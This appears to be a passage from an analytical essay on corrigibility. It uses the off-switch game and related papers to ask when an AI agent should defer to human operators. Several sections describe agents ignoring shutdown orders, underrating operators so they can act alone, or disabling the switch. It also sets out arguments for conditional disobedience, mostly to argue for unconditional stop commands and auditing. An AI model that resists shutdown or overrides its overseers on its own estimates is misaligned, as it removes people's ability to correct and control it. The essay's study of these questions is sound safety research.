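An agent that treats A and B as one person uses the pooled rate, so it bypasses A and loses 0.15 per decision. Judging by this figure alone would underestimate the effect on safety. In 100 such decisions, an agent that acts alone carries out 25 harmful actions. Operator A would let through 2.5 of them but would also block 7.5 good actions.

When the stakes are equal, this is the request threshold with no penalty for asking. The agent should defer if the human is wrong less often than the agent, whose error rate here is 25%. Overconfidence therefore has the same effect as underrating the operator. An agent that wrongly put the chance of a good action at 0.95 would bypass A and anyone else with an error rate above 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

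They did not use a constant error rate. In their model, the human allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. Mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Someone who errs 10% of the time when U is +1 or −1 would err only about 0.14% of the time when it is +3 or −3. A designer should not count on this, since people who approve requests all day can miss even clearly dangerous ones.

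An agent is sometimes plainly right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

### Gains and losses from disobedience

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the question to a long series of orders. Their robot infers the human's preferences from the orders so far, then does what seems best. They proved that with a correct model this robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better unless the human always gives the best order.

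The robot eventually gains more when the human is more error-prone, because there are more mistakes to avoid. But such a human's orders also reveal less about their preferences, so the robot takes longer to learn them. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best.

The gain can become a loss if the robot's model of what the human cares about is wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the human from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed blindly. For example, a delivery robot whose model covers speed and battery use but not noise could interpret an order to take the long way round a ward of sleeping patients only as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient but still ended up with the full gain.

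One method doesn't require knowing β, the parameter that describes how error-prone the human is. It chooses the preferences that make the human's orders most probable. A wrong value of β rescales those preferences without changing which action comes out best. The proof assumes one value of β for all orders, so it doesn't cover a log that mixes orders from operators with different values of β.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model, fitted to each order alone, would have led to the same action. If the model would often have led to a different action, the robot keeps obeying.

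Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how this test can fail. Suppose the robot's software records a good action and a bad one under the same name. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the test and then always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey's main example involves a programming error. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as a large gain. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the human orders.

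Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from doing so. If the designers hard-code obedience to that command, the human can order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. Even this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works.

Repeated interaction can weaken deference even when the software has no faults. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a game of 100 rounds in which the human responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that the proposal was bad, but it stays on and proposes something else because 99 rounds remain. Letting the human also answer "wait" solves this, because "shut off" then means that no other proposal is worth hearing.

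### When the human and the agent know different things

Some apparent human errors come from missing information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which type of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

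| User's system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average value is −1, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because the average value is +2. The overall expected value is 1. This user reasons perfectly but makes the wrong decision in two of the four cases, refusing when the value is +3 and agreeing when it is −1. An agent that looked only at results would estimate an error rate of 0.5, the same as operator B's.

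The assistant can raise the expected value to 1.75 by running old-style code without asking and waiting only when the code is new-style. If it could instead tell the user which type of code it had, the user would never err, and the assistant could always defer, for an expected value of 2. This is another reason to record what the operator could see.

Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, letting the user see the full version number raises the expected value from 1 to 4/3, but the best strategy then has the assistant run one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which letting the assistant send more messages reduces deference. They don't conclude that acting alone is safe in such cases, because the payoffs may leave out things the human cares about.

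An agent's low expectations of an operator can also cause the failure it predicts. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that the shelf will collapse. The operator can't see this and puts the risk at 30%. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so from her point of view its expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

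The robot can either go ahead with the grab or ask the operator first, and asking carries a penalty of 100. It predicts that she would approve, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf comes down. If they both understood a request to mean that the robot had found a hazard, she would stop the grab. The robot's prediction about the operator was correct, so the remedy here is a better way to signal a hazard.

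A person who is bad at a task may still be good at preventing harm. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) simulated an agent crossing a grid with patches of lava, and a supervisor who knew nothing about the agent's goal. When asked, the supervisor picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask near lava and to act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without touching any lava. This supervisor would rarely complete the task alone, so judging them by their success rate at it would badly underestimate their value as a safeguard.

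### Should deference depend on estimated reliability?

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether an agent should ignore a shutdown command when it estimates that the human is wrong. Milli and colleagues suggest that ignoring the command is a feature, while Carey argues that it is a bug. An agent can obey every stop command without asking permission for each action. Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot would be useless if it asked before touching every mug.

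The argument for making deference depend on reliability is that obeying bad orders does harm. With operator B on duty, an agent that always defers gets 0.25 per decision when it could get 0.5. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances, and that technical methods for ensuring shutdown greatly reduce a system's performance. He also thinks the usual arguments for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown need more evidence.

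This position requires the agent's model to be right, including its view of its own actions. Suppose an agent estimates that 75% of its actions are good when the true figure is 40%:

| True share of good actions | Act | Defer to A | Defer to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Bypassing B is the better choice if the agent is right about itself, but if the agent is wrong, even B's coin-flip decisions halve the damage. The agent's calculation is the same in both cases, so the agent cannot use it to tell which row applies.

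This problem motivates the argument for an unconditional stop. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the software contains serious errors. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks deference and a working off switch strictly above the task, so no expected gain on the task can justify overriding the human. Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities will defer, but training a real system to have them is a separate problem.

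Anthropic takes a similar position in its guidance for Claude. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it should not use illegitimate means, such as lying or sabotage, to resist a legitimate attempt to stop it. Anthropic argues for this because humans cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust. Deferring might "lose a little value" if they are good, but it could prevent a disaster if they are bad. Anthropic does not want this behaviour to depend on Claude accepting the argument, and it acknowledges that the approach may be mistaken.

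The value lost by obeying a stop order depends on who can give the order and what stopping does. In 100 decisions, operator B would block 37.5 of the 75 good actions. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, gives the example of the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press and which takes effect immediately. An unnecessary stop can injure riders. An unconditional stop also gives power to whoever controls it, and Anthropic warns that a fully obedient AI would be only as good as the people at the top.

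### Auditing the agent's estimate

A designer who wants an agent to defer more to more reliable humans still needs to check the agent's estimate of their reliability, which is hard to do from the agent's own records. Suppose the agent needs A's approval for 100 actions, of which 75 are good and 25 harmful, but a fault in its values makes it rate all 100 as good. On average, A blocks 7.5 of the good actions and 22.5 of the harmful ones. The agent counts all 30 blocks as errors and estimates A's error rate at 0.3.

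This is the same figure the agent would get by pooling A with B, so an auditor who saw only the number could not tell the two causes apart. Looking at outcomes may not help, because nobody sees what the blocked actions would have done. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to underrate its operators, because a low estimate lets it proceed.

Auditors can estimate an operator's error rate independently by testing the operator on cases with known answers and keeping the results outside the agent's control. They can also require the agent to log the error rate it used in every decision to act alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves, that an agent able to learn about the human's preferences from another source may prefer to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide. An accurate estimate of the operator's reliability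 would not prevent this.

Until outsiders can check such estimates, it is safer to use them to decide when and whom to ask than to decide whether a stop command takes effect. The agent can still send fewer questions to B. If B stops it wrongly, a second person can review the decision and restart the work, as long as the agent has halted somewhere safe. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe state. But Perez found binding requirements for stopping in only seven of 40 AI governance instruments, and none fully specified when a stopped system may start again.
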